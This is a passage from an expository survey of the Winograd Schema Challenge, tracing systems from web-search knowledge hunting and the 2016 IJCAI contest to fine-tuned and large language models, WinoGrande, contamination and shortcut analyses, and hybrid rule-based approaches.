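Unless the evidence for one candidate is at least 30% stronger than for the other, Wikisense tries synonyms, then antonyms, then the nouns themselves, and finally the order in which the words tend to appear. Isaak and Michael chose this sequence by running the system for almost a week on Rahman and Ng's sentences.

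On the 286 published sentences from Davis's collection, Wikisense got 170 right and 89 wrong and left 27 unanswered, so it was right on 65.6% of those it answered. In "The firemen arrived after the police because they were coming from so far away," it correctly chose the firemen, but it also chose them when "before" replaced "after". Isaak and Michael called the difference between these two sentences negligible, but a schema tests whether a system changes its answer when that one word changes. They also note that the score rises to 70% without the pairs for which the system gave the same answer twice, but the system had by definition failed those pairs.

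### One sentence through a knowledge-hunting system

Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning*, start from the view that there is too much common sense to store in advance, whether in a knowledge base or in a neural network. Their program searches the web afresh for each problem. Unlike Rahman and Ng's program, it searches for what happens in the sentence and ignores who the candidates are, so names cause no difficulty. This is how it handles "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak":

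1. It splits the sentence into the clause that introduces the candidates and the clause with the pronoun, and takes out their main phrases, "couldn't lift" and "so weak".
2. It makes a list of search terms for each clause, from the full phrase down to the single word, and adds synonyms from WordNet. It drops terms that have little to do with the rest.
3. It sends pairs of terms to Bing and Google. Each query excludes pages containing "Winograd" or the first candidate, so that the program can't simply find the schema itself with its answer.
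4. It keeps sentences in which the two terms stand close together and two of the expressions refer to the same person or thing.
5. It labels each of these sentences. In "She was so weak she couldn't lift," the weak person is the one lifting, which counts for the man. In "It hurts to lift my leg and its kind of weak," the weak thing is the one being lifted, which counts for the son.
6. It gives each sentence 2 points if either search term is longer than one word and 1 otherwise, plus 2 points if the terms come in the same order as in the schema and 1 otherwise.
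7. It adds up the points. The man gets 97 and the son 72, so the program answers "the man".

The answer is right, but 43% of the points went to the son. The sentence about the leg turned up because one of the queries used "lift" without "couldn't", and people do lift weak things. It scores 3 points because its terms are single words in the right order. "She was so weak she couldn't lift" also scores 3 if the program found it with "couldn't lift", because its terms are longer but in reverse order. The points measure how much a sentence looks like the schema, not whether it is about the same situation.

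On WSC273, the best version found evidence for 199 sentences and got 119 of them right (60%). With random guesses on the other 74, its expected score overall is 57.1%. Random guessing on the 199 would do as well less than 1% of the time, so the system did have some useful knowledge, though not much. Its searches returned 50,110 sentences, of which 3,097 passed the tests in step 4.

Emami and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors. When a person wrote the queries, the system got 118 right at the same rate of 60%, so better queries of this kind would not have helped. They then checked 876 labels by hand and found 81% correct, but fixing the rest did not change the answer to any of the 40 problems involved. The remaining explanation is the evidence itself. For many problems, the sentences on the web supported the wrong answer or did not clearly support either one.

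### How the scores compare

Three of these systems reported results on Levesque's own kind of sentence. They look very different when one considers only the questions each system answered, and much less so when each must answer everything. The last column counts half of the unanswered questions as right:

| System | Sentences | Answered | Right | Right among answered | Whole set, with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
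| Sharma and colleagues | 282 | 53 | 49 | 92% | 58% |
| Isaak and Michael | 286 | 259 | 170 | 66% | 64% |
| Emami and colleagues | 273 | 199 | 119 | 60% | 57% |

Kocijan and colleagues credit Emami's system as the first to beat chance on the whole of WSC273. The scores in the table suggest that both earlier systems had already done so on nearly the same sentences. The argument for discounting those results is that both systems scored lower on other problems, Sharma's in the 2018 retest and Isaak's at the contest.

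### The contest in New York

Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, sponsored a public contest at IJCAI, a large AI conference, on July 12, 2016. The *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* required entrants to bring their programs on a laptop and answer at least 60 questions in each of two rounds, the first using PDPs and the second using schemas. A program needed at least 90% in the first round to enter the second, and 90% in both to win $25,000. Three smaller prizes were available for scores above 65%. An omitted answer counted as wrong, so guessing could not lower a program's score.

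Before the contest, the organizers published 62 sample problems taken from *Nancy Drew*, *Babar* and *Black Beauty*. The contest passages came from other books, among them *Little Town on the Prairie* and *Carry On, Jeeves*, and the organizers changed the characters' names. According to Commonsense Reasoning's *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, the web page with the samples, they also reworked many passages, for instance to fit several paragraphs of story into one sentence.

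Some problems have more than two candidates. In one sample, the narrator asks Dave to fetch a sweater from the other side of a yacht, rests an arm on the rail, and "suddenly it gave way". The candidates for "it" are the sweater, the yacht, the arm and the rail, so a random guess is right one time in four. Charles Ortiz, one of the organizers, told IEEE Spectrum that guessing would have scored 44% on the contest's problems.

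Four teams entered six systems. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, list the results:

| Entrant | Right out of 60 | Score at the event | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | 29 | 48.3% | – |
| Quan Liu, University of Science and Technology of China, system 2 | 29 | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 | 46.7% | 48.3% |
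| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | 27 | 45.0% | – |
| Denis Robert, independent | 19 | 31.7% | – |

Liu's systems had mishandled unexpected punctuation in the input file, so the last column gives their scores on a corrected version. No entry came near the 90% needed for the second round, so it did not take place, and none reached the 65% needed for a smaller prize.

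Most of these scores are what guessing would produce. A guesser would get about 26 right on average, and 29 or more roughly three times in ten. Robert's 19 is low even for a guesser. Only Liu's corrected 35 out of 60 suggests that a program did better than guessing, since a guesser would score that high about one time in fifty. But with six entries, the chance that at least one would score that high by luck is larger.

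Liu's team had used neural networks, as they describe in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016). An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related uses get similar lists. The team adjusted these lists during training to fit the links in ConceptNet, in WordNet and in CauseCom, a collection of causes and effects. The hand-built links influenced the answers without logical inference. The team later reported 66.7% on the PDP task. On WSC273, a system by the same group scored 52.8%, according to Kocijan and colleagues. The lack of twin sentences among PDPs may explain part of the gap.

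### Known sentences and new ones

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to organize the contest, later explained why the other entries did so badly. Most used hand-coded knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, so they did no better than chance on new examples, which the organizers found unsurprising. Kocijan and colleagues don't name these entries. The description doesn't fit Wikisense, which looks up its knowledge for each sentence, so they probably meant the programs from independent entrants.

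A simple calculation shows why such a program fails. Its expected score is

coverage × accuracy where it has knowledge + (1 − coverage) × chance

A program written for the published examples covers all of them and can answer every one. Its coverage of passages from other books is close to zero, which leaves only the last term, 44%. Knowing that a rail can give way under somebody's arm doesn't help with a passage from *All-of-a-Kind Family* in which a mother sits down beside a weeping girl and "she" strokes "her" hair. To reach 90% on the contest's problems, even a program that always applied its knowledge correctly would have needed to cover 82% of passages its author had never seen.

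A perfect score on the published examples is therefore almost no evidence that a hand-coded program can handle new sentences, because its author can reach 100% by adding one rule at a time while coverage of new sentences hardly improves. The author can't notice this while adding rules, because each one fixes a visible failure and the program seems to improve steadily. But a program with enough rules for other people's sentences did not exist, just as McDermott's version II did not.

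In a small experiment in their paper, Isaak and Michael trained a standard machine-learning program on 70% of the published schema sentences and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. The median score was 47%, with a range of 32% to 59%. Schemas are so unlike one another that training on even two hundred of them, with their answers, did not help the program answer the rest.

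Systems that fetch their knowledge on demand are less affected by this, because a sentence they have never seen can be as easy to search for as a familiar one. Emami's program covered 73% of WSC273 without any subject-specific rules. Its weakness was accuracy, though by the same formula even perfect accuracy at that coverage would give only about 86%. With small changes, the same method scored 66.2% on COPA, a test in which a program picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The best system at the time scored 71.2%, and guessing gives 50%.

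Still, Wikisense also fetched its knowledge on demand, and it scored 64% on the published schemas but 48.3% at the contest. Part of the drop came from differences in the test. Chance was six points lower at the contest, and the passages were longer, with more candidates than a system built for two could easily handle. Isaak may also have entered a different version. But the published schemas had been online for years, so developers could see which ones their system failed and change the program, without ever writing a rule for a particular sentence. The contest was the only time these systems faced problems that nobody outside the organizing committee had seen.

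The organizers planned a second contest for early 2018, but it never took place. That June, Trinh and Le (2018) reported in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* that language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text had beaten previous systems on both PDPs and schemas, without an annotated knowledge base.

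## Language models pass the test without written knowledge

Trinh and Le used no rules, parser or search queries. Their method turns the question about a pronoun into one that a language model can answer directly, which is how likely a sentence is. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", it has four steps:

1. Put each candidate in the place of "it". The two versions end "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big".
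2. Have the model go through each version from left to right and give every word a probability, based on the words before it.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the words after the candidate, here "is too big".
4. Choose the candidate with the larger product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.3 and "too" 0.2 in both versions, but gives "big" 0.10 in the version with the trophy and 0.04 in the version with the suitcase. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.006 for the trophy and 0.0024 for the suitcase, so the answer is the trophy.

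Step 3 leaves out the probability of the candidate itself, because the model assigns that probability before it reaches "big". If the model assigned "suitcase" three times the probability of "trophy" after "because the", including that factor would make "suitcase" score higher, 0.0072 to 0.006. Trinh and Le found that leaving out the candidate's probability corrected mistakes of this kind in sentences such as "Sam took French classes from Adam, because he was eager to speak it fluently".

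Comparing the two versions word by word also shows which words most affected the answer. In 97 of 133 questions, the special word was one of the two words that most favored the correct candidate. Trinh and Le took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge".

Trinh and Le's best score on WSC273, 63.7%, came from combining 14 networks. They trained four of these on text from a huge web crawl, selecting the 0.1% of documents that shared the most word sequences with the test questions. This gave them nearly a million documents, mostly stories. A single network trained on these documents scored 62.6%, higher than an ensemble of ten networks trained on other text. Because the selection used the questions, though not the answers, the method was in this respect still a kind of knowledge hunting.

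### From 64% to 90%

Other researchers soon began adapting large models that companies had released instead of training their own. One way is fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of one task. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned Google's BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words. They used Rahman and Ng's sentences and a large set of problems generated automatically from Wikipedia, in which BERT had to work out which earlier noun a hidden word repeated.

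In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues list the scores that followed:

| Date | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun problems? | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le, 14 networks | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, from OpenAI | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Kocijan and colleagues, BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi and colleagues, RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
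| 2020 | GPT-3, from OpenAI | No | 88.3% |

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, on about 40,000 new problems. It became the first system to pass 90% on WSC273, the score that Davis and colleagues had set as "near human". On the PDPs it scored 87.5%, just short of the score required in the first round of the 2016 contest. GPT-3 came close to 90% on WSC273 without any fine-tuning.

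Language models also did well on WNLI, whose test questions come from unpublished schemas. The program reads a sentence, such as the one about the councilmen, and a statement, such as "The demonstrators feared violence", and must decide whether the statement follows. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's group turned the questions back into pronoun problems and reached 74.7%, and by June another group had reached 89%. People score about 96%. The change of format made a large difference, so the first BERT systems had failed partly because of how the questions were posed.

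### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi's group suspected that models were passing the test without common sense, so it set out to build a bigger test with fewer accidental clues. The group paid online workers to write 44,000 problems, called WinoGrande, each with a blank to fill instead of a pronoun. It gave each worker a random topic from WikiHow, a website of practical advice, to keep them from repeating themselves. Other workers checked that people could find the answers.

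A program called AfLite then removed problems that might contain hidden clues:

1. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model turns each problem into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to guess the answers from these numbers, each from a different random part of the data.
3. The program discards problems that more than 75% of the classifiers get right. The classifiers are too simple to reason, so some pattern in the wording has probably given the answer away.
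4. The program repeats the process on the problems that remain.

This left 12,282 problems, of which 1,267 are for validation and 1,767 for a final test with secret answers.

The filter judged each problem separately and often removed one twin but kept the other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that 56% of the remaining problems have no twin, so a program can gain from tricks that pairing would have cancelled out. Word association still solves some of them. When a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and one of them "had terrible nerves recently", the word "nerves" points to Robert. In another problem, the waiter can't cover the round tables with the square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence already contains the answer. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found 82 faulty problems among the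 1,267 in the validation set.

WinoGrande was harder than the original challenge at first. People scored 94% and RoBERTa 79.1%. But in 2021 a fine-tuned model, UNICORN, reached 91.3%, and GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, cites a 2022 estimate that DeepMind's Gopher would need two quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to match people on WinoGrande. That is about 5,000 times as many as the largest open model of 2024 had. Yet training on well-chosen examples had already brought UNICORN within three points of the human score.

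### Scores of newer models

The newest detailed scores on the original schemas are for the leading models of January 2025. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 200 questions, inspected every one that any model got wrong, and dropped five as badly written. The models made these errors on the other 195:

| Model | Errors | Correct |
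|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 98.5% |
| o1, high effort | 5 | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 88.7% |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 80.0% |

The best of these models outscored the people in earlier studies, who averaged about 92%, though those people also answered the badly written questions. Researchers now rarely use tests on which scores have levelled off like this. The original test is solved, and models have improved a lot since January 2025.

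Most of the remaining errors came from the models rather than the questions, since removing the bad questions cut the average number of errors only from 16.6 to 15.0. Most of the models failed on a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They answered that the pen, not the coffee, got full of ink. Pens are normally full of ink, and this strong association probably outweighed what happens in the sentence.

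### Evidence of shortcuts

Several groups looked for ways in which models might have passed the test without the common sense that Levesque thought it required.

Language models can answer some of the sentences by word association, which is enough for the 37 that Trichelair and colleagues identified in 2018. The association can also be with a phrase. In one sentence, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday, where "it" is the old house. In 2021, Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house". But such sentences can't account for RoBERTa's score of 90%. Even if it got all 37 right, it must also have got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

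Trichelair and colleagues also switched the candidates. In one schema, Bob collapses on the sidewalk and sees Carl coming to help, and "he" is very ill. If the names are switched, the answer should change from Bob to Carl. According to the 2020 survey by Kocijan and colleagues, 131 of the 273 sentences still make sense after such a switch. Early language models often kept their original answer, so some of their correct answers had come from a preference for one name. Emami's search program did not have this problem because it ignored the candidates.

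In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored models more strictly, giving credit only for resolving both sentences in a twin pair. A model that gets 80% of sentences right may resolve as few as 60% of the pairs. When they also removed fine-tuning, popular models did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the progress came from training on similar problems, with some help from clues in the test sets and from knowledge leaking out of large training collections. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis covered fine-tuned systems and does not apply to later models that succeeded without fine-tuning.

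Two further collections tested whether models could tell why an answer is right. WinoWhy (2020) contains correct and incorrect explanations for the WSC273 sentences, written by online workers. For WinoLogic (2021), researchers derived each answer in formal logic and then translated the derivation into English, so that no step was missing. Models that resolved the pronouns often could not pick out the correct explanation. This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because people resolve pronouns without noticing and may not be able to explain it either. However, the models only had to recognize a correct explanation, which is much easier than producing one.

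### The verdict of the test's authors

Levesque's two co-authors, Davis and Morgenstern, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and others, and it appeared in a journal in 2023. They conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They write that their main mistake was to assume that a computer must resolve pronouns the way people do.

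In his 2011 email, Hofstadter predicted brute force and also called the councilmen sentence "just one type of example among thousands of types." He feared that a prize would draw clever engineers to that one type and away from the general problem. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, had similar doubts. He told Morgenstern in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he later fine-tuned BERT. In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested making programs explain their answers, but the organizers saw no clear way to mark explanations.

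Kocijan and colleagues also cite failures outside the test, such as GPT-3 failing on an example from Charniak's 1972 thesis, which used demons to understand children's stories. They argue that the facts about trophies and suitcases are the same ones a robot needs to pack a container, but that a fine-tuned model may be able to use them only to resolve pronouns.

### The case that learned knowledge is knowledge

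Trinh and Le argued in 2018 that text records what people know, and that a model trained to predict text learns some of it. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), a reply to their paper, argues that methods based on data can't be serious models of the reasoning that language requires.

The correlation calculus offers an answer to that objection. Its axiom for the trophy sentence is a claim about probabilities, linking a container's being large with things fitting into it. A language model that gives "small" a higher probability after "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too" has learned nearly the same thing. If the axiom counts as common sense when a person writes it down, it is hard to see why the learned version should not. The model can also assign a probability to any sentence, including schemas it has never seen, while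 no hand-written set of axioms ever covered every sentence.

An early remark by Davis also supports this side, because he was then willing to judge statistical techniques in general by how well they handled pronouns. By 2023 they had succeeded at that, though he did not conclude that they were enough for intelligence. He had good reason to change his mind, since he had also seen what else the models got wrong. But the case against them then depends on those other failures, not on the schemas.

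The two sides can agree on what to look for. Someone who knows that large things don't fit into small ones can still use that fact when the wording, the people or the task changes. If a model starts failing after such a change, "knowledge" is too strong a word for what it learned.

### Changing the sentences

Some models have certainly been trained on sentences from the test. Gevers and colleagues cite counts showing that 58% of the original schema sentences appear in RedPajama and about 30% in The Pile, two large collections of training text. To see how much performance depends on familiar wording, they rewrote the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank comes at the end. The trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase. The thing that is too big is the ___."

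All ten models in the main comparison did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande, and from 88% to 66% on 100 of the original schemas, which are more likely to have leaked into training text. Leaked answers don't explain the drop on WinoGrande, though, because the Pythia model also fell, from 63% to 52%, and its training text contains none of the validation problems.

The rewriting also changed the scoring, because with the blank at the end, only the candidate's own probability can be scored. A model may therefore favor a common noun over a rare one regardless of the sentence's meaning. This resembles the error Trinh and Le avoided in 2018, although here the model has processed the rest of the sentence first. Gevers and colleagues tested the ten models, which date from 2022 to 2024, by comparing the probabilities they gave to words, not by asking them questions.

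Han, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge*, changed the people in the sentence so that association points to the wrong answer. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" becomes "The bodybuilder couldn't lift the frail senior because he was so weak." The weak one should still be the one who fails to lift. GPT-4, in its version of April 2024, had these scores on the original schemas and on the altered ones that people wrote:

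| Test | Sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no example in the prompt | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| Original, one example | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Altered, no example | 53.9% | 37.3% |
| Altered, one example | 76.5% | 68.6% |

On the original schemas, the stricter scoring of pairs now lowers results by only five or six points, so that weakness has largely gone. On the altered sentences, GPT-4 did little better than guessing when given no example, but one example raised its score by more than 22 points. A single sentence could hardly do that by teaching it new facts about lifting, so GPT-4 probably had much of the knowledge already and failed to use it.

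The altered sentences are also unfair because Han and colleagues kept only changes that had made another model, Flan-T5, answer wrongly, which was bound to lower scores. A reader may hesitate over a weak bodybuilder too, so some sentences may no longer have the easy, natural reading that a schema needs. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than the GPT-4 of 2024, so these figures don't show how well the newer models would do.

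A model that does better than another on schemas can do worse on pronouns in ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, compared Llama 3.1, a general 70-billion-parameter model, with Maverick, a smaller language model fine-tuned to link expressions that refer to the same thing. Llama scored 82% on WSC273 and Maverick 71%. Maverick scored higher on pronouns from a mixed collection of web and other texts, with 90% against 84%, and on English exam passages, with 94% against 88%. Porada and Cheung suggest that schemas suit language models because the right answer is the noun that makes the most likely sentence when it replaces the pronoun, which is close to what the models learn to predict. Much ordinary text doesn't work this way. A good score on schemas therefore doesn't even guarantee that a program is good at pronouns, the narrower ability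 the test was supposed to measure.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people's judgments with those of GPT-5.4 and other models on whether "they" in Reddit posts means one person or several. Its results suggest that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depend far less on a carefully written prompt than earlier models did, though this is not settled.

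Explanations gave mixed results in Han and colleagues' experiments. When the example in the prompt came with a reason from WinoWhy, Llama 3.1 rose from 65% to 77% on the altered sentences that people wrote, while GPT-3.5 fell from 63% to 52%. A prompt that had the model restate the problem in general terms before answering, with "PersonX" for the bodybuilder and "PersonY" for the senior, helped both, raising GPT-3.5 to 71% and Llama 3.1 to 78%. Sharma's hand-written rule about lifting had also used "person1" and "person2", so that whoever fails to lift is the weak one, however strong he looks.

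## Joining logic to learned knowledge

In the first half of 2019 the best language models still got more than a quarter of the Winograd sentences wrong, and researchers tried to improve them with the kinds of knowledge that symbolic systems use. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Align, Mask and Select*, trained a model on questions made from ConceptNet. Prakash, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Knowledge Hunting and Neural Language Models*, joined a model to a web search through a weighted logical rule. Hong and Bennett wrote rules by hand and used a model only where the rules gave no clear answer. Each group also measured the model without the addition:

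| System | What it added | Test | Without | With | Sentences gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Questions made from ConceptNet | WSC273 | 71.4% | 75.5% | 11 |
| Prakash and colleagues, with BERT | Web search | WSC273 | 63.4% | 71.1% | 21 |
| Prakash and colleagues, with Trinh and Le's networks | Web search | WSC273 | 63.7% | 69.2% | 15 |
| Hong and Bennett, twins split up | Hand-written rules | 40 sentences about thanking | 28 right | 36 right | 8 |
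| Hong and Bennett, twins kept together | Hand-written rules | 40 sentences about thanking | 31 right | 32 right | 1 |

### Training a model on ConceptNet

Language models learn from sentences, so Ye and colleagues turned ConceptNet's links into sentences automatically:

1. Take a link, for example that population is located in a city.
2. Find a Wikipedia sentence that contains both words, such as one that begins "The largest city by population is Birmingham".
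3. Put a blank in place of "city".
4. Look up other things that ConceptNet links to "population" in the same way, and use four of them as wrong answers. Here they were "Michigan", "Petrie dish", "area with people inhabiting" and "country".
5. Train the model to choose "city".

They left out the vaguest kinds of link, which reduced ConceptNet to about 607,000 links, and made 16.3 million questions from these. After training BERT on the questions, they fine-tuned it on Rahman and Ng's sentences and tested it on WSC273. The model in the "without" column had the same fine-tuning but no training on the ConceptNet questions.

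The ConceptNet-trained model got 11 more sentences right because it had a weaker preference for the nearest noun. Both models scored 82.4% when the correct candidate was closer to the pronoun. When it was farther away, ordinary BERT scored 60.6% and the ConceptNet-trained model scored 68.6%. In one schema, Dan has to stop Bill from toying with an injured bird, and "he" is either very compassionate or very cruel. Ordinary BERT chose Bill both times, while the ConceptNet-trained model got both right. When the candidates changed places, the ConceptNet-trained model scored 73.3% and ordinary BERT scored 64.9%.

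But both models got the trophy and suitcase example wrong, choosing the suitcase for "large" and the trophy for "small". Ye and colleagues suspect that phrases like "the suitcase is large" were common in the models' training text.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the facts in ConceptNet. The questions never include the type of link, which only helps to pick the wrong answers, so the model may have benefited mainly from practice at telling similar phrases apart. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of making the questions, but they did so on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test that takes its own concepts from ConceptNet, and not on Winograd sentences. On CommonsenseQA, a smaller BERT scored 58.2% without extra training, 59.1% after training on bare links, 59.4% after training on sentences with random wrong answers, and 60.8% with the full method. *Combining pre-trained language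 models and structured knowledge* (2021), a survey, suggests that word patterns from ordinary text may outweigh what the model learned from ConceptNet, but says that only more testing could settle this.

### Searching the web and weighing the evidence

Prakash and colleagues included Sharma, whose graph-matching program gave an answer only if every part of a rule had a match in the sentence. The new system was less strict. For the councilmen who refused a permit because "they" feared violence, it worked roughly like this:

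1. It searched the web for "refused", "because" and "feared" in that order, with any words in between. It also tried the verbs in their basic form, synonyms such as "decline", and the search without "because".
2. It kept up to ten passages that most resembled the sentence, after discarding any that shared 80% or more of their words with a Winograd problem. In one, a man "refused to give his full name because he feared for his safety".
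3. A program that labels who does what in each event compared the two texts. The councilmen and the man are both the ones who refuse, and "they" and "he" are both the ones who fear.
4. In the passage, the one who refuses and the one who fears are the same person. This is evidence that "they" are the councilmen.
5. The system combined this evidence with the probabilities that a language model gave the two candidates.

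The fourth step applies a single logical rule, which with simplified names is:

```
matches(Candidate, E1) and matches(Pronoun, E2) and similar(E1, E2)  →  same(Pronoun, Candidate)
```

E1 and E2 are expressions in the passage. The rule belongs to probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. A rule holds fully if its conclusion is at least as true as its combined conditions. If a passage made the conditions 0.9 true and the conclusion were only 0.5 true, the rule would fall short by 0.4. The solver chooses degrees of truth that minimize the weighted shortfalls, so strong evidence from the web can outweigh a model that scores the possible answers almost equally.

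In "The woman held the girl against her will," BERT gave "the woman" 0.513 and "the girl" 0.486 as the referent of "her," so it narrowly chose the wrong answer. The search evidence gave "the girl" 0.966, and the combined score for "the girl" was 0.967.

Adding the search to BERT corrected 26 answers and spoiled 5. If the search had been as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times, so the improvement was probably not luck. Of the 131 twin pairs, the number with both sentences right rose from 36 to 57. On the full WSC285, BERT's score rose from 62.8% to 70.2%.

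The mistakes came from irrelevant passages. For a sentence about a man who lifted a boy onto his shoulders, the search found an announcement of a documentary that "lifts the lid" on the lives of female sports stars. A relevant passage can also mislead. In Bennett's example, psychologists refuse a certificate "because they feared leaving their own house", and the passage about the man who withheld his name out of fear would count as evidence that "they" means the psychologists.

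BERT was not fine-tuned on pronoun problems in this experiment. In the same year, Kocijan's group fine-tuned BERT on such problems and reached 72.5% on WSC273 without any search, so the search improved BERT about as much as fine-tuning did. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the search would still help a fine-tuned model. Ye's group did add ConceptNet questions to a model fine-tuned on pronoun problems, and the model then got more sentences right, but the gain was about half as large as the gain from the search.

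### Rules first, with a model to fall back on

Search and ConceptNet both supply knowledge that nobody has checked for the problem at hand. Hong and Bennett preferred knowledge written by hand and tried to make it manageable by restricting the subject. From the 44,000 problems of WinoGrande they took the 171 that contain "thank" or "grateful", leaving out expressions like "thanks to", which usually have nothing to do with gratitude. Five patterns fit 132 of the 171. With A and B for the two candidates, they are:

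| What the sentence states | What it states about the pronoun | The pronoun refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A owes B, and so | the pronoun does good | A |
| A owes B, and so | the pronoun receives good | B |
| A does good to B, because | the pronoun owes | A |
| A thanks B, because | the pronoun is owed | B |
| A thanks B, because | the pronoun owes | A |

No pattern mentions a particular act, so a single one covers cooking, lending and driving somebody to the airport. Sharma's rules, in contrast, usually repeated the verbs of one sentence. The work lies in getting from the verbs to "owes" and "does good". In one of the problems, Kayla has cooked sticky rice for Jennifer, "and she was thanked for making such delicate rice." The program works out who "she" is in these steps:

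1. K-Parser turns the sentence into a graph, in which Kayla does the cooking and Jennifer is its recipient.
2. Hand-written rules assign roles. Kayla becomes a giver, Jennifer someone given something, and "she" someone being thanked.
3. Another rule decides how the two women stand to each other. With its names simplified, it is

```
owes(X,Y) :- role(X,given), role(Y,giver), not explained_by_pronoun_clause.
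```

4. The clause with "she" doesn't explain the cooking, so the rule applies and Jennifer owes Kayla.
5. Being thanked counts as receiving good. The second pattern in the table fits, and "she" is the one who is owed, Kayla.

The condition with `not` matters because a kind act can cause gratitude or result from it. If Kayla cooked rice for Jennifer "because she was grateful", the second clause would explain the cooking. The program would then derive that Kayla does good to Jennifer, the third pattern would fit, and "she" would refer to Kayla, who is repaying a favor.

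The combined system uses the rules' answer when they give exactly one. When they give none, or several that conflict, it uses the answer from the BERT model that Kocijan's group had fine-tuned on pronoun problems.

### Why eight extra sentences became one

Of the 171 problems, 80 have a twin in the collection. Hong and Bennett split these 80 in half, wrote rules from one half and tested on the other, and did this in two ways:

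| | Twins split between the halves | Twins kept in the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| BERT alone | 28 | 31 |
| BERT, fine-tuned further on the first half | 19 | 30 |
| Rules, then BERT | 36 | 32 |

When the twins are split up, every test sentence differs by only a word or two from one the authors had already studied. A rule that assigns roles to "cook" and "rice" for one twin works for the other, and the special word usually decides between two patterns already in the table. When the twins are kept together, the rules have to handle new acts and new wordings, and they got about half as many sentences right.

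A fallback system improves on the model alone only where the rules are right and the model would have been wrong. When the twins were split, BERT alone was right on 70% of the test sentences, so it would probably have resolved about 20 of the 29 sentences the rules got right. That leaves a possible gain of about 9, close to the 8 observed. When the twins were kept together, the rules were right on 15 sentences, and BERT, now at 78%, would have resolved about 12 of them. That leaves a possible gain of only about 3, and any wrong answer from the rules could cancel one of those.

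The lower figure is the better comparison with a real examination, since an entrant in Levesque's contest would not see the twins of the test sentences beforehand. A difference of one sentence in 40 could also be due to chance. K-Parser's output sometimes needed correction by hand, so even with these rules the process was not fully automatic.

Rules benefit from having seen a sentence's twin, but extra fine-tuning on one twin made BERT worse on the other. It got 19 of 40 right, because it tends to repeat an answer when a sentence looks almost identical to one it has seen.

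### What robust accuracy adds

Language models had sometimes kept the same answer when the two candidates were swapped. Hong and Bennett included a check for this in their scoring. For each sentence, they wrote one version with the two names exchanged and three with new names of the same gender, so Kayla and Jennifer might become Tanya and Kayla, or Lindsey and Christine. A system gets credit only if it resolves the original and all four variants. Random guessing would earn credit about 3% of the time.

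On this measure, BERT dropped from 28 to 25 with the twins split up and from 31 to 28 with the twins together. The rules' score did not change either time, because they refer to givers and thankers and never to names. The combined system dropped from 36 to 34 with the twins split up and from 32 to 29 with them together. In the latter, harder comparison, it still scored one sentence higher than BERT alone. The rules made the system only slightly steadier because they decided too few sentences.

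Robust accuracy can reveal a program's preference for particular names, but only the twins can reveal a preference for a position in the sentence. A program that always chose the first person mentioned would pass all five versions or fail all five, so its robust accuracy would be no lower than its ordinary accuracy. The measure also depends on names, because Hong and Bennett could only swap candidates that were things or groups, which made two versions instead of five. More than 90% of the thanking sentences have people's names as candidates, compared with about half of WSC273.

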